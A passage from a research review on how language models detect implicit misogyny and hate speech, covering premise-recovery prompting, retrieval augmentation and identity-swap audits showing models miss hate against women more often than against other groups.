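*Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri et al., 2024) uses much the same claim and warrant as a worked example in its prompts. For a nearly identical sentence, it gives a different premise, that women can't understand football. Either premise fits, so a model's answer is reasonable if it gives either one. Both premises are about women in general, which makes the sentence misogynistic. By contrast, "I can't stand Anna talking about football" needs only a premise about Anna, such as that she shouts.

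### A test in which every text is misogynistic

Muti and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether language models can recover such premises. Their Italian dataset, ImplicIT-Mis, has 1,120 Facebook comments from late 2023 and early 2024. A team member who had been a target of misogyny collected them from replies to news about women and from pages known to tolerate misogyny. Some are very indirect, such as "woof woof", an example in the team's labelling guidelines that calls a woman a dog without using the word. The English dataset, SBIC+, has 2,409 posts, nearly all from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 65 from *Latent Hatred*. The team removed posts with explicit slurs for the target group.

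They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two open models that are small and old by 2026 standards. A plain prompt asked only whether the text was misogynous. Other prompts asked the model to first state either the implied assumption or the claim and the warrant. Each prompt had a zero-shot version, with no worked examples, and a few-shot version, with several.

Every text in both datasets is misogynistic, so the only available score is recall, the share of texts that the model flags. A program that flagged every text would score 100%. The table gives recall in per cent. "Recount" counts Llama's refusals to answer as detections, while the main results count them as misses.

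| Prompt | Llama, Italian | Mistral, Italian | Llama, English | Llama, English, recount | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, zero-shot | 59 | 5 | 61 | 61 | 32 |
| Plain, few-shot | 74 | 26 | 72 | 83 | 42 |
| Assumption, zero-shot | 54 | 5 | 45 | 89 | 26 |
| Assumption, few-shot | 48 | 46 | 62 | 91 | 69 |
| Warrant, zero-shot | 56 | 35 | 45 | 64 | 37 |
| Warrant, few-shot | 73 | 56 | 59 | 84 | 60 |

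Older classifiers trained on labelled posts caught only 38% of the Italian comments and 34% of the English posts, so Llama beat them with every prompt. But asking Llama for a premise didn't improve its recall in Italian. With few-shot prompting, recall fell from 74% to 48% when Llama had to give the assumption, and stayed about the same when it had to give the warrant.

Mistral's recall rose a great deal when few-shot prompts asked for a premise, but the examples in the prompts may explain this. The plain prompt had three misogynistic examples and three harmless ones, while the prompts that asked for a premise had only three misogynistic ones. Mistral may simply have learned to say yes, and recall can't rule this out because it doesn't count harmless texts wrongly labeled as misogynistic.

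The recount, which treats refusals as detections, reverses the English result for Llama. In the main results, asking for the assumption lowered few-shot recall from 72% to 62%. In the recount, it raised recall from 83% to 91%. For the zero-shot version of that prompt, recall was 45% in the main results and 89% in the recount, so Llama must have refused about 44% of the posts. A refusal would be a useful warning to a website only if the model seldom refused harmless posts, which can't be checked here because the datasets contain none. Llama answered every Italian comment, so refusals don't affect the Italian results.

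### Where the premises went wrong

Muti and colleagues then read 150 of the generated premises in each language, the Italian ones from Llama with the few-shot warrant prompt and the English ones from Mistral with the few-shot assumption prompt. Only about a third of the Italian premises and half of the English ones were correct. The table shows how many texts fell into each of their seven error types.

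| Error | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference with no more specific cause | 42 | 34 |
| Failed to recognise a named person | 17 | 0 |
| Took figurative language literally | 14 | 1 |
| Took the message to mean the opposite, or endorsed it | 12 | 9 |
| Mistranslated the text | 10 | – |
| Gave a correct premise but called the text harmless | 3 | 4 |
| Missed irony or sarcasm | 2 | 26 |

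In English, irony caused many of the errors. In one joke, a husband complains that his wife objects to the pet name "sandwich making machine". Mistral interpreted this as a private conversation that made no generalisation about women. In Italian, errors more often came from missing background knowledge. One commenter compared a woman unfavourably with "Pozzi", who "didn't sing". The comment is an insult because Moana Pozzi was a famous porn actress, but Llama concluded that Pozzi was the better singer.

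BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts, did not show how often the premises were wrong. Mistral's English premises scored 0.82 against those written by people. Muti and colleagues took scores at this level as a sign that the models agreed with people, but when they read these premises themselves, they found that half were wrong. A wrong premise can share a topic and most of its words with a right one.

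A correct verdict also doesn't show that the model understood the text. In English, 37% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong premise. The paper reports 100% for Italian, but that contradicts its own count, in which about a third of the texts had both a correct premise and a correct verdict.

Llama misclassified some texts when asked to reason, even though it had classified them correctly with a plain few-shot prompt. Muti and colleagues examined 50 of these texts in each language and found that the model tended to treat an insult to a woman as a remark about people in general. When a commenter called a woman an "anorexic liar", Llama's response was that anorexia affects men too. Muti and colleagues object that the Italian word has a feminine ending, so the target is clearly a woman. The ending does identify the target, but the comment still needs a premise about women, perhaps about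 how they ought to look, before it becomes more than a personal insult.

In a later audit of nine models, Muti and colleagues (2025) replaced the open question with a list of 13 types of misogyny, such as victim blaming and double standards. The best macro-F1 was 0.16 in English and 0.22 in Italian, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for random guessing. The models often matched words in the post to words in the label. For example, a post mentioning "the next girl to reject me" was labeled "rejection of feminism".

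GPT-4o-mini did better on English posts when it explained them in its own words than when it chose labels. Its explanations were right for 76 of 100 posts, while at least one of its chosen labels was right for 64. In Italian the figures were almost equal, at 62 and 61. But many of the explanations counted as right were vague. Muti and colleagues suggest asking for both a label and an explanation, since a label at least specifies the kind of misogyny.

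### Looking up the missing background

If a model doesn't know who Pozzi was, a program can look her up. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, with Llama 3.1 8B. The program drew on three sources: Wikipedia pages on people, feminism and violence against women; Wiktionary slang entries, about 22,000 in English but only 530 in Italian; and passages on how misogyny works from two scholarly books.

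The program finds the names in a comment and its headline and fetches the matching Wikipedia pages. It scores each sentence on a page, giving three points for mentioning the person, two for a word such as "femicide", and one for being among the first three sentences. It keeps at most eight sentences per page, then drops those whose meaning is too far from the comment's. The model receives the remaining sentences along with the comment, writes the implied assumption and gives a verdict.

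A post proposes Elena Cecchettin as woman of the year, and one comment under it calls for "dignified" silence. Without Wikipedia, Llama gave the unstated premise as "women are exploited to attract audiences". With the retrieved Wikipedia page, which covered her sister Giulia's murder by an ex-boyfriend and Elena's public statements blaming a patriarchal society, Llama gave the right premise, that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified.

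The table shows how often each source returned anything and the model's recall with that source. The Italian figures are for prompts in Italian, and all of them include the headline.

| Source | Found something, Italian | Recall, Italian | Found something, English | Recall, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.5% | – | 96.6% |
| Wikipedia | 87.4% | 88.1% | 3.4% | 96.2% |
| Slang | 9.7% | 91.6% | 57.1% | 80.6% |
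| Books | 29.6% | 92.3% | 40.8% | 72.3% |

Adding the headline alone raised Italian recall from 83.8% to 86.5% with Italian prompts and from 77.1% to 89.1% with English ones. Wikipedia added little beyond the headline, and with English prompts it lowered recall to 85.3%. It helped with particular comments, like the one about Cecchettin, but across the whole dataset it never beat the best result with the headline alone.

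It is hard to attribute the gain from the slang prompt to the slang itself. The dictionary had entries for fewer than one in ten Italian comments, yet recall rose by five points. If the team scored all the comments, the entries could account for this gain only if the model had previously missed more than half of the comments that had them, and it had missed only 13.5% overall. The slang prompt also had different instructions and a different worked example, which may explain part of the gain. The same problem affects the comparison with the books.

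None of the sources helped in English, and the books lowered recall by 24 points. Crescenzi and colleagues point out that SBIC+ requires less outside knowledge because many of its posts are explicit jokes, some with slurs that the original filtering missed. The model also had almost no room to improve, since it already flagged 97% of the posts.

Retrieval helped the explanations more. Two of the researchers rated explanations of 100 texts in each language from 0 to 2 for how well the evidence supported them, without knowing which system had written each one. In Italian, the average rose from 0.59 without retrieval to 0.93 with the books. In English it hardly changed, at 1.35 and 1.36. In Italian, the raters preferred an explanation based on retrieval 88 times and the one without it 18 times. In English, the counts were 86 and 27. These counts overstate the advantage, because retrieval supplied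 two or more of the competing explanations for most texts. But the books still did best after an adjustment for this, at 41% against 22% in Italian and 54% against 46% in English.

An explanation can also draw on the wrong part of what the program retrieved. One man commented on a post about a woman who covers up at night for safety, writing that men risk a beating for a single wrong word. The program returned a slang term for baring one's breasts because the post contained similar words. The term didn't help explain the comment, which belittles women's fear by presenting men as the real victims.

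### Benevolent sexism in Parliament

Detecting benevolent sexism takes the same kind of inference, because kind words can rest on a restrictive premise. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested newer models on speeches about women's right to vote and hold office. One example is Ian Paisley's remark, while welcoming a female Speaker in 1992, that "a woman has a tenderness that some males do not have." The praise assumes that women have a distinct nature, which earlier speakers had used as a reason to keep them out of politics.

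Two researchers spent about 40 hours each labelling the same 300 speeches for hostile and benevolent sexism, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The table gives agreement beyond chance.

| Comparison | Hostile | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher with the other, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the final labels | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 with the final labels | 0.51 | 0.47 |
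| DeepSeek V3 with the final labels | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final labels | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The models weren't necessarily better than the researchers. Khursheed and colleagues explain that discussion had removed many mistakes from the final labels, which made them easier to match than one person's first judgement. The low agreement between the researchers matters more, because it means that even people who know the theory often disagree about whether a speech is sexist. For example, a minister in 1941 exempted married women from compulsory military service. One researcher called this benevolent sexism and the other saw no sexism, and they settled on benevolent sexism.

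All four models agreed better with the labels on hostile sexism than on benevolent sexism. The gap is large only for DeepSeek, and with 28 hostile and 54 benevolent speeches, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The published counts and agreement scores imply that Claude caught 12 of the hostile speeches and 23 of the benevolent ones, or 43% of each, so benevolent sexism was no harder for it to find. Both kinds were hard to find, partly because the speeches are long (a median of 890 words) and the sexism may be in one sentence. The prompt was also strict, requiring a direct quotation for every flag and ruling out flags on speeches that fitted none of the listed subtypes.

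A speaker's position on women's rights doesn't reliably show whether their argument is sexist. Across the whole collection, Claude found sexism in 54% of speeches against women's political rights and 21% of those in favour. The sexism in the supportive speeches was nearly always of the benevolent kind. In 1867, for example, Sir George Bowyer supported votes for women but thought it would be "manifestly indecorous" for them to attend election meetings. Since Claude missed more than half of the sexist speeches in the labelled sample, the true shares are probably higher.

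### Insulting a man through a woman

Language and culture also affect which premises a reader can supply. *Online Misogyny in the Levant* (2026), by 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, examines 58,798 abusive posts in Levantine Arabic published on Facebook and X between January and April 2026. It found that 55.2% of the posts used language that degrades women, but only 21.3% of all the posts were directed at a woman. Of the misogynistic content, 46.3% was aimed at a man through an absent woman, such as his mother, sister or wife.

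Telling a man to ask his sister where she was last night is misogynistic even though the target is a man, and Toulmin's scheme shows why. The ground is a hint about the sister's behaviour, and the claim is that the man deserves contempt. The warrant linking them is that a woman's sexual conduct decides the honour of the men in her family. Without knowledge of this convention, a model may interpret the remark as only an odd question, while a model that considers only the target will classify it as a quarrel between two men.

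Such posts also fit poorly into moderation categories. 7amleh explains that harassment rules cover attacks on an identifiable person, while hate speech rules cover attacks on a group as a group. Here the person attacked is a man, but the contempt is for women. A classifier might therefore recover the premise and still have no suitable label for the post.

Only 18% of the posts that degraded women were rated at the top level of severity, compared with 53.6% of abuse unrelated to gender. 7amleh attributes this to severity scales that put the most weight on physical violence and may underrate sexual degradation and threats to a person's honour. A website that removed only the most severe posts would leave most of the misogyny up. These figures come from abusive posts, so they don't measure how common misogyny is in Levantine Arabic posts overall.

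### Reading in a premise that isn't there

A reader who looks for a sexist premise can find one behind almost any remark about a woman. If someone says a female colleague seemed upset in a meeting, a suspicious reader could supply the premise that women are too emotional for the job. Asking a model "What are the implied assumptions of the text?" encourages this kind of reading, because the question presupposes that there are some and the model can always supply a familiar stereotype.

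Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, had five small models sort 2022 tweets about female British MPs into sexist, anti-sexist and neither. The tweets were posted around events such as a newspaper story that accused Angela Rayner of crossing and uncrossing her legs to distract Boris Johnson. The models labelled far too many tweets as sexist and often mistook criticism of sexism for sexism. The best macro-F1, from a version of Mistral 7B, was only 54 out of 100. The models' confidence was a poor guide to these errors. Most models were about as confident on tweets that divided the human annotators as on tweets that didn't.

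Some of these false alarms may come from how the team chose its labels. Three people labelled each of 510 tweets, and the team took the label with the fewest votes, to preserve minority views. If two people called a tweet sexist and one chose "neither", the final label was "neither", and a model that called it sexist was marked wrong. The other 833 tweets had one annotator each, so this rule can't explain all the errors. Dutta and Banducci didn't ask the models for a premise, so their results show that models over-read but not that asking for premises makes them do so more.

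Human labellers can also read too much into a text. SBIC+ labels as misogynistic a joke about someone whose ex was hit by a bus and who then lost their job as a bus driver. Mistral answered that the text makes no assumption about women, which Muti and colleagues recorded as a wrong inference. But the joke never identifies the ex as a woman, and its malice targets one person. Mistral's answer seems right, yet a model that read misogyny into the joke would have scored better.

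The parliamentary results show that a model can look for unstated premises with few false positives. By the same calculation as before, Claude wrongly flagged only 2 of the 272 speeches without hostile sexism and 9 of the 246 without benevolent sexism. Requiring it to quote the speech and name a subtype may have helped, though this probably also contributed to the misses.

Another safeguard would be to have the model look for an innocent warrant as well as a sexist one. The complaint about women talking about football has no obvious innocent warrant, but the remark about lowering standards to hire more women can have one, depending on what prompted it. The model would therefore need the earlier messages before flagging that remark. To test this safeguard, researchers would have to run the same prompts on harmless remarks about women, which ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+ don't contain.

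## Testing whether women are protected less than other groups

Muti and colleagues tested models only on texts about women. A model that misses a third of the implied hate in those texts might also miss a third of the implied hate against Muslims, which would suggest that it detects implied hate poorly in general. Researchers have to compare groups to find out whether women are protected less, and many comparisons are unfair because they use different test sentences for each group.

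### Why raw error rates mislead

Suppose a model misses 5% of explicit hate and 50% of implicit hate, whoever the target is. A test set has 100 hateful posts about Muslims, of which 80 are explicit, and 100 about women, of which 20 are explicit. The model will miss 14 of the posts about Muslims and 41 of the posts about women, although it treats both groups alike.

Real hate speech varies with its target. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that classifiers trained on hate against some groups struggle to detect hate against others. The wording seemed to depend more on whether a group was defined by gender, race or another trait than on its social power. Many of the typical words came from stereotypes and histories specific to one group.

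*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on hate against ten groups. The average AUC was lowest for women, at 0.57, and highest for LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and two smaller models could find dehumanizing language. The models tended to report it too often when the targets were gay men and to miss it when they were refugees and immigrants. Neither study used the same sentences for every group, so differences between the posts may explain some or all of these results.

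### The same sentence with seven groups

An identity-swap test removes this problem by changing only the name of the group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used the 421 templates that exist in the same form for all seven HateCheck groups, which gives 2,947 sentences. Of the templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless.

For each group, Wang and Song calculated an excess error, which shows how much more often a model gets that group's version of a sentence wrong than the other six versions:

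Δ(g) = (1/T) × Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) × Σₕ e(t, h) ]

Here T is the number of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it names group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the six other groups, h. Wang and Song calculate the result separately for hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and for harmless ones, where an error is a false alarm.

One of the hateful templates is "I really can't stand [group] like you". The model Hy4 Preview classified it as hateful for every group except women.

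| Version | Error | Average error of the other six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each of the other six groups | 0 | 1/6 | −0.17 |

If the model had also missed the sentence about immigrants, the difference for women would have been 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If it had missed all seven versions, every difference would have been zero, because the sentence would have been hard whichever group it named. The last step is to average the differences over all the templates. A model that missed only the women's version of 27 hateful templates and made no other mistakes on the 325 templates would have an excess of 27/325, or 8.3 percentage points, for women.

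### What four models missed

Wang and Song ran four Chinese models on 24 and 25 September 2026. They prompted each model for a label ("hateful" or "non-hateful"), a confidence score and a brief reason, without defining hate speech. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck, the share of hateful templates on which its verdict changed with the target group, and its excess misses for women in percentage points.

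| Model | Balanced accuracy | Verdict changed with the group | Excess misses for women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

The gap is clear for Hy4 and DeepSeek. GLM's interval also excludes zero, but only just, and with four models, seven groups and two kinds of error, one or two such results could easily be due to chance. MiniMax had the lowest overall accuracy and the smallest differences between groups.

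The gap barely affects overall accuracy because it involves so few of the test sentences. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, or 1.2% of the 2,563 hateful sentences in HateCheck. Catching them all would have raised its balanced accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. But the published figures imply that Hy4 missed 9% to 10% of the hateful templates when they named women, compared with an average of 1% to 1.5% for the other groups. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare how much explicit hate different groups receive would therefore undercount hate against women by about 8% relative to hate against the other groups.

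The 32 missed sentences weren't obscure. Eight expressed strong dislike in plain words, four contained profanity, and nine had unusual spellings. Hy4 tended to miss a sentence in both its normal and altered spellings, so its misses weren't random. A website couldn't use the models' stated confidence to find the misses, because that confidence was about the same for errors on every group.

Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, with an excess of 2.9 points. No other group had an excess clearly above zero in any of the four models.

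Raw false-alarm rates can be misleading when groups are tested on different kinds of sentences. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still a mistake, but it is a different problem from flagging sentences just because they mention Black people.

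### The reasons the models gave

The models generated a short reason with each verdict, so Wang and Song could compare a model's reason for a sentence about women with its reason for the same sentence about another group.

| Model and sentence | Reason for "non-hateful", naming women | Reason for "hateful", naming trans people |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4: "I really can't stand ... like you" | "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" | "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" |
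| DeepSeek: "I have so much disdain for these ..." | "personal disdain toward 'these women'" | "strong disdain toward transgender people as a group" |
| GLM: "So sick of being around ... like you" | "personal frustration toward an individual" | "hostility and disgust toward trans people" |

Hy4's first reason is particularly odd because it describes the dislike as based on gender, which is normally what makes an attack hate speech. Another reason in the full explanation is that the sentence doesn't dehumanise women or call for violence. The sentence about trans people does neither, but Hy4 still classified it as hate speech.

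To count such cases, Wang and Song looked for two groups of set phrases in the models' reasons. Phrases in the first group were used to deny that the sentence attacked a protected group or to call the hostility personal, and those in the second to refer to a protected group or characteristic. They counted a template as a contrast if the reason for missing the women's version had a phrase from the first group and the reason for catching at least one other version had a phrase from the second. Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of 30 missed templates, DeepSeek in 9 of 16, GLM in 4 of 6, and MiniMax in neither of its two.

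The search probably inflates these counts. Its phrases for personal hostility include "toward a woman", but the published description lists no equivalent for a Muslim or an immigrant, so a reason that mentioned hostility "toward a Muslim" would not count as calling the matter personal. The pairs in the table don't depend on this phrase, so the contrast is real, but its exact frequency is uncertain.

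The comparison also sets reasons for "non-hateful" verdicts against reasons for "hateful" ones. A model has to explain why a sentence is or isn't an attack on a group, depending on the verdict it has just given, so some contrast would appear whichever group it missed. When Hy4 missed hate against immigrants, 60% of its reasons contained phrases from the first group of phrases, compared with 73% for women. Wang and Song found that the type of excuse differed, with Hy4 often treating hostility to immigrants as political opinion, for example about who should be in government, and hostility to women as a private quarrel.

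### Does "woman" mean the same thing in the template?

An identity-swap test works only if the seven sentences deserve the same label. That is doubtful for some templates, because "woman", unlike "trans person", is an everyday word for an adult. Someone who says "I can't stand that woman" may have no better way to refer to a neighbour whose name they don't know. But if they say "I can't stand that trans person", they have chosen to mention a characteristic they could have left out, and listeners will reasonably suspect that it matters to the speaker.

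Some of the misses could be excusable. GLM and DeepSeek did not flag a threat to murder "that woman" as hate speech, and both described it as aimed at an individual. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of its members "for being a part of that group", and the threat doesn't say why the speaker wants to kill her. Any website should remove such a serious threat, but a careful moderator might well classify it as violence rather than hate speech.

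Not all the misses can be explained by reading the sentence as an insult to one person. Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. "Women like you" is a mixed case, since it insults one person as a type of woman. Wang and Song haven't reported how many misses are about women in general and how many could refer to an individual. Splitting the 325 templates this way would be easy and would show how much of the gap comes from the grammar of the sentences.

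### Adding a definition

The gap could also have arisen because the prompt didn't define hate speech. Wang and Song therefore reran the 2,947 sentences with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. That definition lists the protected characteristics as age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation.

| Model and group | Excess misses without the definition | With the definition | Change, with 95% interval |
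|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The definition didn't close the gap for women, but it may help somewhat. Both of the larger gaps shrank, while GLM's barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.5 points. The intervals are wide enough to include a reduction of about four points or none, so Wang and Song's claim that the definition left the gap unchanged is too strong.

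The result for immigrants is clearer. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that the definition's list doesn't mention immigrants. But the list does include national origin, and HateCheck's makers placed immigrants under that characteristic, so Hy4 applied the definition very literally. If a website pastes its policy into a prompt, the model could miss hate against a group that the policy's writers thought they had covered.

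Wang and Song conclude that models follow a definition when it leaves something out but not when it adds something. One model's response to one omission is weak evidence for a general rule. A simpler explanation is that the definition covered a point the models already got right. The reason they give is that the sentence doesn't attack the woman because of her sex, and seldom that sex isn't a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't help decide whether an attack is based on sex. It may even make the models more likely to answer that it isn't, because it requires the abuse to be aimed at people for belonging to the group. An instruction that contempt for "women like you" counts as an attack on women might be more useful, but this is untested because Wang and Song tried only one definition.

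### What a stated reason can prove

A model's explanation is a text that it generates, and it may not describe what produced the label. Wang and Song accept this, citing research on unfaithful explanations, and treat the reasons as the criteria that a model states. In their prompt the reason comes last, after the label and the confidence score, so it may be a justification for a choice the model had already made. (They left any hidden reasoning at each model's default setting, so some models may have worked through the question first.)

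The study contains good evidence that the models don't use their stated criterion, or at least don't apply it consistently. All four models made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck sentences, when chance would have produced about three. In 24 of the 26, they labeled a sentence hateful that HateCheck labels non-hateful because it abuses an individual or a group that isn't protected. One of these sentences is "You are human garbage", which mentions no group. All four models flagged it, which they would not have done if they excluded personal abuse from hate speech. Yet three of them did not flag insults to women, on the ground that those insults were personal.

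The cause could be much simpler. For example, the training data may link the word "women" less strongly to the label "hateful", and the models may add the explanation about personal dislike afterwards. Their stated reasons can't show whether this is so. Researchers could test it by rewriting the missed sentences so that they can't be read as personal, then checking whether the models catch them.

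The reasons still matter because people rely on them. A moderator who sees "personal dislike toward a specific individual" next to a post can use it to justify leaving the post up. If a model gives this reason for posts about women but not for posts about trans people, its users get inconsistent advice, regardless of how the model reached its decisions. Unlike a list of error rates, comparing the reasons also suggests what to test next.

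### Earlier results from the same templates

Röttger and colleagues reported a gap for women in HateCheck's first results, published in 2021. They tested their two BERT models and two commercial services, Perspective API and Two Hat's SiftNinja, on the same 421 templates. The table gives percentage accuracy on hateful and harmless templates combined.

| Group | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
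|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

Wang and Song's formula gives an excess error for women of 36 points for the first BERT model and 12 for the second. The second model did worse on disabled people, with an excess of 30. Since the two models had the same architecture, their training tweets probably caused the difference between them. Perspective treated all seven groups almost identically. SiftNinja's figures are also close together, but it labelled nearly everything harmless, so it protected every group poorly.

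GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, ran it on HateCheck in the autumn of 2023 and reported an "error rate" of 47.6% for women, with no other group above 14.2%. These figures must be each group's share of the model's errors, because the seven add up to about 100 and the model caught 98% of all the hateful sentences. They are consistent with a total of 63 misses, 30 of them about women. HateCheck has roughly equal numbers of sentences for each group, so about 9 would be expected if the model treated the groups alike. Kumarage and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a verdict of "hateful", so fewer refusals on sentences about women could explain part of the gap.

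Wang and Song see the return of the gap in such different models as a sign of a structural problem. The pattern is suggestive, but the gap has shrunk from 36 points in the worst model of 2021 to 8 in the worst of 2026, although the older figure includes false alarms. Perspective in 2020 and MiniMax in 2026 did about as well on women as on other groups in these templates, so the gap isn't unavoidable in automated detection.

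### Why another audit found women the best protected

The audit of five commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues seems to contradict this. Overall, the services moderated posts about women more accurately than posts about other groups, although OpenAI's service did worst on posts about women in the ToxiGen dataset.

One reason for the disagreement is that the audit used a different set of posts for each group. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are fair only if the labels are correct and no group has more borderline cases than the others.

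The measure matters just as much, because Wang and Song counted misses while the audit used AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose a service scores a hateful post about women 0.45 and a harmless one 0.05, and scores a hateful post about Muslims 0.90 and a harmless one 0.30. Both hateful posts score above both harmless ones, so the AUC is a perfect 1. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the service catches the hateful post about Muslims but misses the one about women. Pinned AUC, the version used in the audit, also blurs differences between groups, because in half of the sample used to calculate the score for women, most posts are about other people.

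In the audit's identity-swap test, words for women raised scores far less than "gay" did. This result fits Wang and Song's findings better than the AUC scores do. The test compared women with men, whereas Wang and Song compared women with six other groups that often face hate. A service can score a sentence about women slightly higher than the same sentence about men and still score it well below the same sentence about gay people.

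A weak reaction to the word "women" could explain both findings. It would prevent false alarms on harmless posts about women, and false alarms made up a large part of the errors for some other groups in the audit. It would also cause misses when a sentence is only moderately hostile and detection depends on the name of the group. This explanation is inferred from the two sets of results, and neither team tested it directly.

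The type of system may matter too. The audit covered commercial services built for moderation, as they stood in 2024, while Wang and Song tested general models with a short prompt. Results from Debevc and colleagues give this some support. They also used AUC and found it lowest for women in prompted general models, so the difference in measure can't explain their result, although the different posts could.

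### Disabled people, immigrants and groups that attract false alarms

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran an identity-swap test on scores instead of verdicts. For each of 333 HateCheck templates, they scored seven versions, each naming a different group, and subtracted the median of the seven scores from each score. Averaging these differences for a group shows whether naming it tends to raise or lower the score. They tested Perspective, two research classifiers (HateBERT and ToxDect) and two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3.

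Every system gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect, which was trained specifically to reduce bias, had the largest shift, raising scores for sentences about Black people by 33.9 points. The larger Llama Guard model was less biased than the smaller one.

To test how this affected detection, Jin and colleagues used GPT-HateCheck, in which GPT-3.5 wrote more natural sentences for most of HateCheck's tests. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each system missed.

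| Group | HateBERT | ToxDect | Perspective | Llama Guard 3, 1B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 | 75 | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Disabled people | 39 | 77 | 45 | 24 | 7 |
| Immigrants | 24 | 64 | 42 | 19 | 21 |
| Trans people | 22 | 65 | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| Gay people | 13 | 19 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Black people | 14 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Muslims | 15 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

These systems also protect some other groups poorly. Perspective missed more hate against disabled people and immigrants than against women, and the larger Llama Guard missed hate against immigrants most often. The sentences in this table differ from group to group, which could explain the differences in misses. But the groups whose names lowered the scores in the swap test, women and disabled people, are also among those with the most misses here, so the sentences alone are less likely to be responsible.

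The same bias also appears in Perspective's precision. Of the sentences about women that it flagged, 98% were hateful, compared with 84% of those about Black people. This would be expected if Perspective reacted weakly to "women" and strongly to "Black people". *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme example of a strong reaction, in which Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that called gay people awesome.

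Perspective's results also suggest that HateCheck can understate gaps between groups. In 2020, Perspective's accuracy on the original HateCheck templates was almost the same for all seven groups. Most of those sentences are so blunt that a slightly lower score would still be above the threshold. On GPT-3.5's sentences, where scores are probably closer to the threshold, Perspective missed 38% of the hate against women and 5% of the hate against Muslims.

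The content of the hate may also contribute. Jin and colleagues used another language model to rate how warm and how competent each sentence made its target seem. On average, the hateful sentences about women made their targets seem the least cold of the seven groups, but they tied with those about disabled people for making their targets seem the least competent. Classifiers were most accurate on sentences with extreme ratings, so a sentence that treats women as likeable but incapable might be easier to miss than one that treats a group as a threat. But GPT-3.5 wrote all these sentences, so the ratings reflect its stereotypes and may not match what people post.

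Jin and colleagues also tested a correction. If a group's name lowers scores by 0.1 on average, the correction adds 0.1 to the score of every post about that group. This cut Perspective's miss rate from 38% to 22% for women and from 45% to 25% for disabled people, and precision fell by only two or three points. It hardly changed Llama Guard's results, because most of its scores are close to 0 or 1 and a small shift doesn't move them across the threshold. A website would have to identify the target of each post before applying the correction, which is difficult when the post only implies the target.

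### Implied sexism and American models

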